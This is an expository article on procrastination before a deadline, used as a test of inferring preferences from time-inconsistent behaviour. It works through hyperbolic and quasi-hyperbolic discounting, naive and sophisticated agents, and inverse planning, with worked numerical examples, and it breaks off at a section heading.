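# Procrastination before a deadline as a test of inferring preferences from time-inconsistent behaviour

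## The deadline task and the terms needed to analyse it

Preference inference means working out what someone values from the choices they make. Economists, cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers all practise it, and their methods usually assume that people do roughly what is best by their own standards. Procrastination before a deadline is a small, familiar case for testing that assumption. A person has ten days to do one unpleasant job. The job takes a day and brings a payoff once it is finished, but the payoff shrinks a little with each day of delay. An observer sees only the person's daily choices, which are to wait until the last useful day and then work. Each day, the observer has to estimate how much the person cares about the payoff and whether they will ever do the job. An observer who assumes the person plans well will interpret the delay as indifference, and will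 then have to explain why the person did the job at the end.

### The task as a decision process

*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2016), an online textbook, models this situation as a Markov decision process. This is a standard way to describe a sequence of choices by specifying the states an agent can be in, the actions available in each state, and the state and utility that result from each action.

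The deadline task has two states, job not done and job done, plus a count of the days left and the waits so far. While the job is not done, the agent can wait, which uses up a day, or work, which moves it to the job-done state. There it collects the reward and has no more decisions to make.

Waiting has zero utility on the day it happens. Working has utility −w on the day of the work, and the reward arrives one step later. The reward is R minus ε for every earlier wait, so an agent that waits t times and then works loses w that day and receives R − tε the next. The name "waiting cost" for ε is slightly misleading, since ε reduces the final reward rather than the agent's utility on the day it waits.

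In the code that accompanies *Modeling Agents*, w is 1, ε is 0.1 and the process lasts ten days. Suppose R is 4. Working on day one brings −1 and then 4, a net gain of 3. Each wait reduces that gain by 0.1, so working on day nine brings −1 and then 3.2, a net gain of 2.2. Day nine is the last day when work can earn the reward, because an agent that first works on day ten gets the −1 but the process ends before the reward arrives. The last-minute finisher therefore waits eight times, so N, the number of waits, is 8.

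Without discounting, the job is worth doing on day one if R exceeds w, and still worth doing on the last useful day if R − Nε exceeds w. With these numbers, R must exceed 1 on day one and 1.8 on the last useful day. Delaying has no benefit, because the work gets no easier and the agent learns nothing new. An agent that adds up its utilities without discounting and makes no mistakes therefore works on day one or never.

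Discounting can make the agent put off the task because the reward comes a day after the effort. If both came on the same day, an impatient agent would have good reason to hurry, because a net gain today beats a smaller net gain tomorrow. With the one-day gap, whenever the agent decides whether to work, the effort is immediate and the reward comes later.

### Choosing with some noise

People do not always take the option they rate highest, and models of choice usually leave room for slips. The most common device is the softmax rule, under which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its expected utility:

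C(a; s) ∝ e^(α · EU(s, a))

Here C(a; s) is the probability of action a in state s. EU(s, a) is the utility the action brings now plus the utility the agent expects from its later choices. The parameter α sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. At α = 0 it chooses at random, and as α grows it approaches exact maximising. With only two actions, the probabilities depend on the difference in EU, so if the agent rates working higher than waiting by Δ, it works with probability 1/(1 + e^(−αΔ)).

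If one day's delay causes a loss of Δ = 0.1, an agent with α = 1 works with probability 0.52, barely above chance. The probability rises to 0.73 at α = 10 and above 0.9999 at α = 100. An agent with a given α makes more mistakes when the difference between options is small than when it is large, which is a fair description of many human mistakes.

A softmax agent is unlikely to make the same mistake many times in a row when the stakes are more than trivial. If the α = 10 agent faced that same gap every day, it would wrongly wait on 27 percent of days. It would wrongly wait eight days in a row only about three times in 100,000, whereas a procrastinator does so every time.

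### Discounting and changes of mind

Discounting means giving less weight to a utility the further away it is. Exponential discounting multiplies a utility d days away by δ^d, where δ is a constant no greater than 1. Hyperbolic discounting multiplies it by 1/(1 + kd), where k is the discount rate and k = 0 means no discounting. The hyperbolic factor drops steeply over the first few days and then flattens.

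The difference matters when one agent judges the same pair of options at two times. A standard laboratory question is whether a person would prefer $100 after 30 days or $110 after 31. According to *Modeling Agents*, most people prefer the $110, but a significant proportion reverse that preference when day 30 arrives and the $100 is available immediately. The table gives the value of each payment under three discount functions, treating dollars as utility. The last column uses the quasi-hyperbolic or β–δ form, which gives today's utility full weight and multiplies all later utility by βδ^d.

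| | Exponential (δ = 0.95) | Hyperbolic (k = 1) | Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.8, δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100, judged on day 0 | 21.5 | 3.2 | 80 |
| $110, judged on day 0 | 22.4 | 3.4 | 88 |
| $100, judged on day 30 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $110, judged on day 30 | 104.5 | 55 | 88 |

The exponential discounter values both payments more as they get closer, but each extra day of waiting always multiplies the value by the same factor δ, so the ratio between the two values and the agent's choice stay the same. For the hyperbolic discounter, an extra day barely reduces the value when it is the thirty-first day of waiting (a factor of 31/32), but halves it when it is the first. This agent prefers the $110 at first but ends up taking the $100, although only the date has changed. An agent whose rankings can reverse in this way is time-inconsistent.

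For these two payments, any k above 0.1 produces the hyperbolic reversal, so the discount rate need not be extreme. With k = 1, the hyperbolic agent changes its mind once the $100 is less than nine days away, whereas the quasi-hyperbolic agent changes its mind only on the day itself. Economists use the β–δ form widely because it is easier to handle in proofs. For the deadline task, where the conflict is between today and tomorrow, the two curves usually give similar predictions.

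The economist Robert Strotz proved in 1955 that, in continuous time, exponential discounting is the only kind that leaves an agent's best plan unchanged as time passes. We should therefore expect almost any way of discounting the future to create some conflict between earlier and later selves, and it would be surprising if untrained people happened to discount exponentially.

### Naive and sophisticated agents

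An agent's plans depend on both its discount curve and its predictions of its own later choices. A time-inconsistent agent can get those predictions wrong. A naive agent expects its later selves to carry out the plan it prefers today. A sophisticated agent knows that its later selves will have different preferences, and correctly predicts what they will choose.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) model the difference between naive and sophisticated agents with a single term, the delay used in discounting. When a naive agent imagines a decision three days from now, it adds those three days to the delay of each option, which places the options on the flat part of the discount curve. A sophisticated agent resets the delay to zero, so it evaluates the options as it will on the day. Both agents use a delay of zero when they actually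 act. The naive agent therefore plans one kind of choice and makes another, and never expects the discrepancy.

They illustrate this with a walk to dinner. Alice and Beth have similar preferences, and both would rather eat at a vegetarian café than at a doughnut shop. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to the café, passes the doughnut shop, and goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated, foresees this and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. But if every route ran past doughnuts, Beth might well give in too, and knowing this, she might head straight for the nearest doughnut shop. Similarly, in the choice between $100 and $110, a sophisticated agent would pay a small fee on day 0 to lock in the larger sum, while a naive agent would see no reason to.

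In the deadline task, the naive agent is the one that can put the job off every day until the last, each time expecting to do it the next day.

### Inferring preferences from choices

Preference inference uses a model of choice to infer an agent's preferences from its actions. The observer writes down a set of possible agents, each with its own utilities, noise level and perhaps discount rate, and gives each a prior probability. The model gives the probability of the observed actions for each candidate, and Bayes' rule turns these into a posterior: P(agent | actions) ∝ P(actions | agent) · P(agent). Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning or inverse planning, and structural estimation in economics is closely related. The answer can only be as good as the set of candidates. If every candidate is a good planner with softmax noise, the observer can only explain a bad choice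 by concluding that the agent made a random error or wanted the bad outcome.

Neither explanation fits someone like Fred, a smoker in *Modeling Agents*. Fred smokes every day, has tried several times to quit and still wants to. He knows the health effects and has learned from experience what the cravings are like, so ignorance does not explain his smoking. A daily habit is also far too regular to be a string of random slips. Under a noise-only model, his behaviour implies that he likes smoking more than he likes being a non-smoker. The model may still predict his behaviour very well, which makes the mistake hard to notice. Evans and colleagues point out that a model can predict well and be wrong about what the person values.

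According to the textbook, a craving changes what Fred wants rather than what he believes, because beliefs change in response to evidence and a craving is not evidence about the world. This counts against the explanation that Fred plans well but each craving briefly gives him a false belief that smoking is worth it. People like Fred also buy patches and throw cigarettes away, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that he prefers smoking and doesn't mean what he says about quitting. An observer of the deadline task has no such evidence, because the record shows only that the person waited, though they may have planned every evening to start the next morning.

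Evans and colleagues also gave a numerical example of the error. Their agent walks to dinner three times and ends up at the doughnut chain twice and the vegetarian café once. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and treats one of the walks as noise. A model that allows for naive and sophisticated discounters gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, even though it went there less often. This mild lean towards the café becomes stronger if the prior makes large random errors less likely.

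The researchers then asked 120 people to rate explanations for walks like Alice's and Beth's. The highest-rated explanations were that the walker was giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Participants had already seen the walker choose the café twice, so they had good reason to think of temptation. The result supports the claim that people explain each other's behaviour in terms of temptation. It cannot show that such explanations are correct, because the walkers were drawings on a grid and had no preferences to check them against.

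### Where the example comes from

Strotz's work concerned inconsistent plans in general. The economist George Akerlof did much to connect it to everyday procrastination in a 1991 lecture, where he described his own failure to post a package. Kleinberg and Oren (2014) retell the story as a deadline problem in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*. Akerlof must send the package on one of the next n days. Sending it takes a one-time effort of c, and each day he delays brings a loss of x. The effort is the same on any day, so the best plan is to send the package on the first day. But if the effort seems greater today than tomorrow by more than x, he will decide every morning to send it tomorrow. The actual package left months later, when a friend offered to include it in a larger shipment.

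The deadline task has the same structure as Akerlof's model, with c in the role of w and x in the role of ε. But Akerlof's losses accumulate day by day, while in the deadline task they all come out of the final reward. Akerlof also pointed out in his lecture that the exaggeration can be tiny. *Time-inconsistent Planning* (2019), a later paper with almost the same title as Kleinberg and Oren's, credits him with showing that even a very small bias towards the present can cause arbitrarily large losses when repeated over enough decisions.

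Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin gave procrastination a precise meaning in 1999. As the lecture slides *Naive QH Discounting* (2024) present their definition, an agent procrastinates when it waits although a time-consistent person with the same δ would act. They called the opposite fault, acting when that person would wait, "preproperation". Delay alone is therefore not procrastination. Someone who skips a job that was never worth doing is behaving sensibly, but an observer can't distinguish them from a procrastinator until the last useful day. In the slides' example, a term paper becomes more burdensome to write as the deadline approaches. In the deadline task, the work is equally burdensome every day and the reward shrinks instead.

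Evans and his co-authors took this material from economics and used it to test inference. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, where Evans then worked, announced the textbook as a guide to building richer models of human planning that include biases and limits. Its chapter "Time inconsistency II" presents the deadline task as the "Procrastination Problem". In a later chapter, "Joint inference of biases and preferences I", two models update their estimates after each day's choice to wait or do the work. Only one of the models allows for naive discounters. Evans and his co-authors chose a last-minute finish because it is typical of people, and a method for learning what people want should be able to handle it.

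## Why a naive hyperbolic discounter waits until the last day

Preferences over effort can reverse just as preferences over money can. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a choice made on 1 February between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They suggest that virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but that most people would put the work off when 1 April came. They present this as a familiar fact about people, not as an experimental result.

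Every day in the deadline task, the agent chooses between working now and doing the same work tomorrow for a slightly smaller reward.

### How the naive agent forms its plan

Evans and colleagues define the agent with two equations, each of which uses the other:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

C(a; s, d) ∝ e^(α · EU(s, a, d))

The delay d is the number of days between now and the decision the agent is imagining. The first equation discounts the utility of action a in state s for that delay, then adds the expected value of everything that follows, with the delay one day longer. There, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent expects to take in it. The second equation is the earlier softmax rule with the delay included. The recursion stops when the process ends.

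To evaluate waiting, the agent has to predict its next action, a′. The naive agent draws this prediction from C(a′; s′, d + 1), but when it reaches s′ it will choose with d = 0.

Suppose k = 4. On day one, the agent predicts whether it will work on day two, discounting from day one. The effort is one day away and has a weight of 1/5, while the reward is two days away and has a weight of 1/9, so a unit of effort counts 1.8 times as much as a unit of reward. On day two, the effort has its full weight of 1 and the reward has a weight of 1/5, so a unit of effort counts five times as much. The agent therefore expects to be much more willing to work on day two than it will be.

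The agent in this model cannot learn from its broken plans. By day eight it has broken seven plans to start the next day, and it makes the eighth with the same confidence. Real people presumably notice the pattern eventually. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, call it central to their analysis that a person either never fully learns the size of the problem or keeps underestimating it case by case even after recognising it in general. The second possibility seems more plausible, since many people admit that they always leave things late and still believe they will start this particular job tomorrow.

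### What each working day is worth

Without noise, all the simulated future selves would carry out whichever plan the agent likes best today, because they use today's weights. The recursion then reduces to comparing the possible working days and picking the best, or giving up if none is worth more than zero.

After n waits, the value of working d days from now is

V(d) = −w/(1 + kd) + (R − ε(n + d))/(1 + k(d + 1))

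The first term is the discounted effort. The second is the reward, reduced by ε for each wait so far and each wait still planned, and discounted for one more day than the effort.

Take w = 1, ε = 0.1, k = 4 and R = 8, with ten days on the clock, so that the last useful day comes after N = 8 waits. On day one:

- Working now is worth −1 + 8/5 = 0.60.
- Working tomorrow is worth −1/5 + 7.9/9 = 0.68.
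- Working in two days is worth −1/9 + 7.8/13 = 0.49, and later days are worth less still.

On day one the agent waits, firmly intending to work on day two. It would rather work at once, which it values at 0.60, than leave the job until the deadline on day nine, which it values at only 0.16. Discounting makes working tomorrow look better than working today, but the delay grows from one day to eight because the agent wrongly predicts what it will do tomorrow.

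### When the agent waits

The agent prefers tomorrow to today when V(1) is greater than V(0). The difference between them is

V(1) − V(0) = wk/(1 + k) − k(R − εn)/((1 + k)(1 + 2k)) − ε/(1 + 2k)

The first term is what the agent gains, at today's weights, by delaying the effort a day. The second is what it loses by delaying the reward a day, and the third is what it loses because the reward shrinks. On day one of the example, these are 0.80, 0.71 and 0.01, so the agent gains 0.08 by waiting. The shrinking reward is the only real disadvantage of delay in the task, but it hardly affects the decision.

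Multiplying through by (1 + k)(1 + 2k)/k gives the waiting condition:

R − εn < w(1 + 2k) − ε(1 + k)/k

In the example the right-hand side is 9 − 0.125 = 8.875. A reward of 8 is below that, so the agent waits.

It is enough to compare today with tomorrow. Working d days from now beats working today when

wk(1 + k/(1 + kd)) > k(R − εn)/(1 + k) + ε

and the left-hand side gets smaller as d grows. If tomorrow does not beat today, no later day does. The agent may still prefer a later day to tomorrow once it has decided against today. With R = 2, for instance, its favourite on day one is day three, worth 0.03, ahead of day two at 0.01. Either way it does nothing today.

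On the last useful day, the alternative to working is giving up, which is worth zero. The agent works if −w + (R − εN)/(1 + k) is positive, which gives the last-day condition:

R − εN > w(1 + k)

In the example, the reward has fallen to 7.2 by day nine, still above the break-even value of 5. Working is worth −1 + 7.2/5 = 0.44, and the agent finally does the job.

### Why one wait leads to the next

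The right-hand side of the waiting condition does not change from day to day. The left-hand side, R − εn, falls by ε with every wait. So if the agent waits on day one it will wait on day two as well, and on every day after that until the last. Each wait also makes the next one slightly more attractive, as the example shows:

| Day | Reward if the agent works today | Value of working today | Best alternative | Choice |
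|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 0.60 | 0.68 (work tomorrow) | Wait |
| 2 | 7.9 | 0.58 | 0.67 (work tomorrow) | Wait |
| 5 | 7.6 | 0.52 | 0.63 (work tomorrow) | Wait |
| 8 | 7.3 | 0.46 | 0.60 (work tomorrow) | Wait |
| 9 | 7.2 | 0.44 | 0 (give up) | Work |

As the reward shrinks, working today loses value faster than working tomorrow. Each 0.1 drop in the reward lowers the value of working today by 0.02, because the reward has a weight of 1/5, but lowers the value of working tomorrow by only 0.011, because the weight there is 1/9. The advantage of waiting therefore grows from 0.08 on day one to 0.14 on day eight.

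The naive agent is most reluctant to work on day eight, the day before it does the work. The only change on day nine is that it can no longer put the work off until tomorrow. The approaching deadline therefore doesn't make it start around day six or seven, as one might expect.

The agent also lets a day pass if working that day has negative value, which happens when R − εn is below w(1 + k). This too becomes more likely as the reward shrinks, so it can't produce a late start either. Without noise, then, the agent can only work on day one, work on the last useful day, or never work. If such an agent started on day four, something outside the model must have happened, such as a slip, a change in the reward or a visit from the boss.

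Softmax noise makes the three outcomes less certain, by an amount that depends on α. At α = 100, the agent in the example still waits eight times and then works with a probability above 0.999. At α = 10, it waits on day one with a probability of only about 0.64. The advantage of waiting is already small, and it shrinks slightly because the agent allows for noise in its own later choices, which reduces the value of waiting from 0.68 to 0.66.

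### How much discounting it takes

For the agent to finish on the last day, the reward must be small enough for it to wait on day one and large enough for the job to be worth doing after N waits. Putting the two conditions together gives

w(1 + k) + εN < R < w(1 + 2k) − ε(1 + k)/k

The table shows what this means for a ten-day task with w = 1 and ε = 0.1.

| Discount rate k | Never works | Works on the last useful day | Works on day one |
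|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | R below 1.7 | No value of R | R above 1.7 |
| 1 | R below 2.8 | No value of R | R above 2.8 |
| 2 | R below 3.8 | R from 3.8 to 4.85 | R above 4.85 |
| 4 | R below 5.8 | R from 5.8 to 8.875 | R above 8.875 |

A last-minute finish needs some reward to fit between the two bounds, and one does only if

wk² − ε(N + 1)k − ε > 0

With these numbers the condition is k² − 0.9k − 0.1 > 0, which factors into (k − 1)(k + 0.1) > 0, so k must be above 1. This is steep discounting, since even at k = 1 a reward one day away has half the weight of an immediate one. An agent with milder hyperbolic discounting might abandon the job or do it immediately, but would not wait until the last day.

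With a longer deadline, the agent must discount more steeply to wait until the last day and still finish the task, even though long deadlines are usually thought to encourage procrastination. The minimum steepness is about 0.57 for a five-day task, 1.95 for a twenty-day task and 2.93 for a thirty-day task. Because the reward shrinks with each wait, it has to start out larger under a longer deadline for the task to be worth finishing on the last day. A larger starting reward will prompt the agent to work on day one unless it discounts more steeply.

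The "never works" column includes some agents that considered the job worth doing on day one. Suppose k = 4 and R = 5.5. On day one, working now is worth 0.10 and working tomorrow is worth 0.40, so the agent waits, planning to work the next day. By day nine the reward has fallen to 4.7, working is worth −0.06, and the agent gives up. An agent with R = 3 also starts out planning to work the next day, but it never finds working immediately worthwhile.

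### If the agent pays for each wait at once

So far, the penalty for waiting has been subtracted from the final reward. A small change in when the penalty applies is enough to change what the agent does. Suppose the agent instead loses ε on each day it waits, then receives the full R after working. The total loss from a given number of waits is the same as before.

For the agent in the example, working today is still worth 0.60. Working tomorrow is now worth −0.1 − 1/5 + 8/9 = 0.59, so the agent works today.

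The waiting cost used to arrive with the reward, two days away, where it had a weight of 1/9. Now the agent feels all of it on the day. The waiting condition becomes

R < w(1 + 2k) − ε(1 + k)(1 + 2k)/k

and the bound falls from 8.875 to 7.875. The change does not cure procrastination in general, since an agent with R = 7 would still wait. The example happens to lie between the two bounds.

The timing of the harm from delay matters when applying the model to a real task. Some delays do harm every day, such as putting off treatment for a toothache, while others do harm only at the end, such as handing in a paper late and losing marks. The model predicts more procrastination over the paper, even if the total harm is equal.

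### If everything after today has the same discount

Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting with δ = 1, all utility after today has the same weight, β. After n waits, working today is worth −w + β(R − εn), and working tomorrow is worth β(−w + R − ε(n + 1)). The reward appears in both with the same weight and cancels out. The agent waits when

w(1 − β) > βε

The left-hand side is the extra weight the agent gives to effort because it falls today, and the right-hand side is the discounted cost of one day's delay. Neither side depends on R. With w = 1 and ε = 0.1, the agent delays if β is below 0.909. An agent with β = 0.9 therefore puts off the job until the last useful day, whether the reward is 2 or 2 million. On that day it works if β(R − εN) exceeds w, which here means R above 1.91.

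The hyperbolic agent with k = 4 works on day one for any reward above 8.875. Moving a reward from one day away to two cuts its hyperbolic weight from 1/5 to 1/9, so the agent loses more by waiting when the reward is large. Under β–δ discounting with δ = 1, the same move leaves the weight unchanged. Both kinds of discounting can produce the daily postponement, but a bigger reward stops it only in the hyperbolic case. The hyperbolic agent also needs a stronger bias to postpone. It has to discount tomorrow by more than half, whereas a 10 percent discount on the future is enough for the β–δ agent.

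The agent is completely indifferent to R only if δ is exactly 1. If β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99, the agent works on day one once R exceeds about 34. That is still a huge reward for one unit of effort, so the β–δ agent remains much harder to hurry.

*Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Sarver, 2024) gives a general version of the waiting condition. When the cost of working is a constant c, a naive agent procrastinates as long as the reward falls by less than ((1 − β)/β)c from one period to the next. Setting c = w and the fall equal to ε gives the condition above. When the reward is constant and the cost rises, the agent procrastinates as long as each period's cost is less than 1/β times the previous period's.

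In the best-known example in this literature, the sacrifice grows with each delay. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe someone who must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. The reward for the report is the same whenever it is written, and β is 1/2, so future losses count half as much as present ones. On the first Saturday, a naive person compares missing a film worth 3 today with missing one worth 5 next week, which feels like a loss of only 2.5, so they go to the cinema. They compare 5 with 4 the next week and 8 with 6.5 the week after, and put off the report both times. On the last Saturday they have to write it and miss the best film.

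The size of the reward does not affect the decision to wait, as in the deadline task under β–δ discounting with δ = 1. Unlike that task, however, this example does not allow giving up, because the report is compulsory, so a procrastinator always finishes it.

O'Donoghue and Rabin argue in their 2000 paper that a person plans to do whichever task has the greatest long-run net benefit, but that whether they ever do it depends on how its immediate cost compares with what a brief delay would lose, and very little on the long-run benefit. Offering someone a better option can therefore stop them from doing a good one, because they may plan to do the better one instead and keep putting it off.

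The same thing can happen in the deadline task. Let β = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, and suppose the job has a quick version with w = 0.3 and R = 2. Doing it today is worth 1.30 and doing it tomorrow is worth 1.28, so the agent does it on day one. Now add a thorough version with w = 1 and R = 4. Doing the thorough version today is worth 2.20 and doing it tomorrow is worth 2.32. The agent drops the quick version, plans to do the thorough one the next day, and repeats that plan every day until day nine. O'Donoghue and Rabin's model has no deadline, and such a person may never do either version.

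A bias as small as the one Akerlof had in mind can lead to large losses because the β–δ condition depends only on the gain and loss from waiting one more day. Take β = 0.99, w = 1, ε = 0.01 and R = 8. The agent gains 0.01 by putting off the effort and loses 0.0099 through the smaller reward, so it waits. If the last useful day comes after 600 waits, the agent ends with a net gain of 1 instead of the 7 it could have had by acting on the first day.

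### Deadlines in continuous time

Assuming that a person decides once a day is a simplification, and the result might depend on it. *Procrastination, Self-Imposed Deadlines and Other Commitment Devices* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2021) analyses a task that a person can do at any moment up to a deadline T. The reward is fixed and arrives shortly after the work. The effort required, x, drifts up and down at random. Even a time-consistent person therefore has a reason to wait, because the task may get easier, so delay in this model is not always a mistake.

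The model divides a person into a present self and a future self. The present self is in control for a random length of time and multiplies the future self's utility by β. The results are sharpest in the limit where the present self is in control for only an instant. A naive person then does the task at the deadline T or not at all, except in the trivial case where the cost falls to zero.

Let V̄ be the value of the reward after ordinary exponential discounting, and let x be the cost of the effort. Working now is worth βV̄ − x, because the effort is immediate and the reward goes to the future self. If a time-consistent person would work now, the naive person expects their future self to do so in a moment, which is worth β(V̄ − x). Working now is at least as good as waiting only if x ≤ βx, which is impossible for any positive cost when β is below 1. If a time-consistent person would wait,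 waiting is worth more than β(V̄ − x), so the naive person waits too.

For example, let V̄ = 10, β = 0.8 and x = 5. Before the deadline, working now is worth 3 and putting it off for a moment is worth 4, so the person waits. At the deadline the choice is between 3 and nothing, so they work. If the cost at the deadline were 9, working would be worth −1 and they would give up, even though the reward exceeds the cost. In general, they work at T only if x is no more than βV̄. This has the same form as the last-day condition under β–δ discounting, where w must be less than β(R − εN).

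As the gap between decisions shrinks, so does ε, the loss from waiting until the next one. As ε goes to zero, every β below 1 satisfies the condition w(1 − β) > βε. Frequent chances to start therefore make a naive agent worse off, because the agent seems to lose almost nothing with each postponement.

When the present self keeps control for longer, the result is less stark but broadly similar. Hyndman and Bisin simulated a million random cost paths with β = 0.8 and a reward of 10. Some naive people had a low enough cost at the start and did the task immediately. Very few did it between then and the deadline, when completions jumped sharply. The rest never did it. The deadline task has the same three outcomes, although here the cost changes constantly and could in principle have prompted people to start at any time.

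Hyndman and Bisin also show that without a deadline, in the same limit, a naive person never does the task when it takes any effort. The hyperbolic agent with k = 4 and R = 8 would not do it either. After 30 waits its reward would have fallen to 5, and working that day would no longer be worth the effort. It would still plan to start the next day, which would seem to be worth 0.34.

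## How agents with the same preferences come to act on different days

The naive agent with k = 4 does the job on day nine. Other agents facing the same job, with R = 8, w = 1, ε = 0.1 and day nine as the last useful day, may do it earlier or never. All of these agents assign the same utility to the effort and the reward, and differ only in how they weigh the future and how they expect to act later. For simplicity, we assume that each agent always picks the option it rates higher.

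### Why an exponential discounter never finishes late

An agent that does not discount gains 7 by working on day one and 0.1 less for each day it waits, so it works on day one. An exponential discounter gives the reward less weight because it comes a day after the effort. After n waits, it values working at once at

g(n) = −w + δ(R − εn)

The agent values working d days later at δ^d · g(n + d), the value of working on that day discounted for the days in between. Each wait lowers the reward, so g falls as n rises.

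If g(0) is positive, the agent works on day one. On every later day g(d) is smaller than g(0), and discounting cannot increase a positive value. If g(d) is zero or negative, working on that day is no better than giving up. If g(0) is negative, g is also negative on every later day, and the agent never works. If g(0) is zero, the agent is indifferent on day one and will not work later. No value of δ makes the agent wait a few days and then work.

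With R = 8, the dividing line is δ = 1/8. An exponential agent with δ = 0.2 and a hyperbolic agent with k = 4 both give tomorrow's reward a weight of 1/5, and both value working today at 0.60. But the hyperbolic agent values working tomorrow at 0.68, while the exponential agent values it at only 0.12. The delay therefore requires both steep impatience and a discount curve that flattens after the first day.

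The proof relies on delay bringing no benefit. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes a task in which waiting brings a larger reward. At each step, the agent can take the reward on offer or move on to the next, in the sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.9 plans to take the third reward, and takes it. An agent that counts only the present step and the next always prefers the next reward, so it moves on forever and collects nothing. Effort that varies randomly from day to day can also give a time-consistent agent a reason to wait.

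Lattimore and Hutter also make Strotz's result more precise. Exponential discounting is the only time-consistent kind if the agent applies the same curve afresh each day, but an agent whose weights belong to fixed dates keeps to its plans whatever the shape of the curve. Suppose an agent works out the k = 4 weights on day one and never recalculates them. Like the naive agent, it prefers on day one to do the job on day two. When day two comes, it still prefers day two and does the job, which is how the naive agent expects its later selves to behave.

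### The sophisticated agent

A sophisticated agent with k = 4 has the same weights as the naive agent every day, but it knows what its later selves will do. We can find its choices by working backwards from the last useful day.

On day nine the reward is 7.2, so working is worth −1 + 7.2/5 = 0.44 and the agent works. On day eight, working is worth 0.46 and leaving the job to the day-nine self is worth −1/5 + 7.2/9 = 0.60, so the agent waits. On day seven, the agent knows that waiting means a delay of two days, because its day-eight self would wait too. Waiting is therefore worth −1/9 + 7.2/13 = 0.44 and working is worth 0.48, so the agent works. The table continues this back to day one and repeats it for R = 7.

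| Day | Work now (R = 8) | Wait (R = 8) | Choice | Work now (R = 7) | Wait (R = 7) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.44 | 0 | Work | 0.24 | 0 | Work |
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.60 | Wait | 0.26 | 0.49 | Wait |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.44 | Work | 0.28 | 0.37 | Wait |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.62 | Wait | 0.30 | 0.29 | Work |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.46 | Work | 0.32 | 0.52 | Wait |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.64 | Wait | 0.34 | 0.39 | Wait |
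| 3 | 0.56 | 0.47 | Work | 0.36 | 0.31 | Work |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.67 | Wait | 0.38 | 0.56 | Wait |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.49 | Work | 0.40 | 0.41 | Wait |

With R = 8, the agent would work on any odd day if the job were still undone, so it does the job on day one. It would rather work on day two, but it knows that its day-two self would leave the job until day three. With R = 7, the agent waits twice and works on day three. The naive agent finishes on day nine in both cases. Awareness shortens the delay without reducing the agent's dislike of effort today. Some of the margins are small. With R = 7, working on day six beats waiting by only 0.012, so a little noise would make this schedule less predictable.

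In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin explain the repeating pattern by the longest delay a person will tolerate. With R = 8, the agent accepts a delay of one day but not two, so it would work on every second day. With R = 7, it accepts two days but not three, so it would work on every third. The deadline determines which days these are. If the last useful day were day ten, the R = 8 agent would work on even days and so would do the job on day two.

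O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* proves that when a job must be done exactly once, a sophisticated person never finishes later than a naive one with the same bias. A sophisticated person may even finish earlier than a time-consistent one. In one example, a person must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper is worth 12 if written on Friday and 18 on either other day, but writing it means missing televised sport worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. A time-consistent person writes on Saturday, for a net gain of 10. A naive person with β = 1/2 puts it off until Sunday. A sophisticated person with the same β foresees that on Saturday they would put it off until Sunday, so they write on Friday. In the deadline task, a sophisticated person cannot finish earlier than a time-consistent one, because the best day is already the first.

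### Partial naivety

Most people probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Someone who knows that they put things off may still underestimate how much. O'Donoghue and Rabin represent this with two numbers, the person's true β and the value β̂ that they expect their later selves to have. A sophisticated person has β̂ = β, a fully naive person has β̂ = 1, and a partially naive person has a β̂ between β and 1.

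An agent with β = 0.8 and δ = 1 faces the same job as before. If it works now rather than d days later, the effort weighs w(1 − β) more and the reward is worth βεd more. It therefore accepts a delay of d days if w(1 − β) > βεd. Here that means 0.2 > 0.08d, so it accepts a delay of two days but not three. A sophisticated agent would work on day three, six or nine if the job were still undone, so it does the job on day three.

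If the agent expects its later selves to have β̂ = 0.85, it believes they would accept a delay of only one day, so it expects to work on day three, five, seven or nine. On day one it waits, planning to work on day three, because a two-day delay is acceptable. On day three it waits again, because day five is only two days away. It keeps waiting in this way until day nine, when it does the job, just as a fully naive agent would. With β̂ = 0.82, the agent would correctly expect its later selves to accept a two-day delay, and would finish on day three.

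O'Donoghue and Rabin proved that, in any given situation, someone close enough to full sophistication does not procrastinate. They also proved that any error about oneself, however small, leads to endless procrastination in some situation. They conclude that economists should not assume complete sophistication merely because people are mostly sophisticated.

### How a mild bias causes a long delay

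For the same reason, a slight present bias can be harmless to one person and harmful to another. A sophisticated β–δ agent will accept a delay of d days only if the total loss, εd, is less than w(1 − β)/β, which is about 0.01 when β = 0.99 and w = 1. The naive agent with this β, ε = 0.01 and 600 possible waits lost 6 of the 7 it could have gained. A sophisticated agent with the same parameters would work on day one, because it would accept a delay of one day and no more.

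O'Donoghue and Rabin's theorem covers any schedule of rewards and costs in which none exceeds some limit X. They measure loss by long-run utility, which gives the present no extra weight. When costs are immediate, a sophisticated person's largest possible loss shrinks to zero as β approaches 1, but a naive person's is 2X for every β below 1. This is because the naive person decides again each day to delay, and each delay seems to do little harm, whereas the sophisticated person decides to delay only once and knows how long the delay will be.

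The advantage of sophistication depends on the effort coming before the reward. When the reward comes first, the danger is acting too soon, and sophisticated people can do worse than naive ones because someone who expects to give in tomorrow has less reason to hold out today.

### Starting a project and not finishing it

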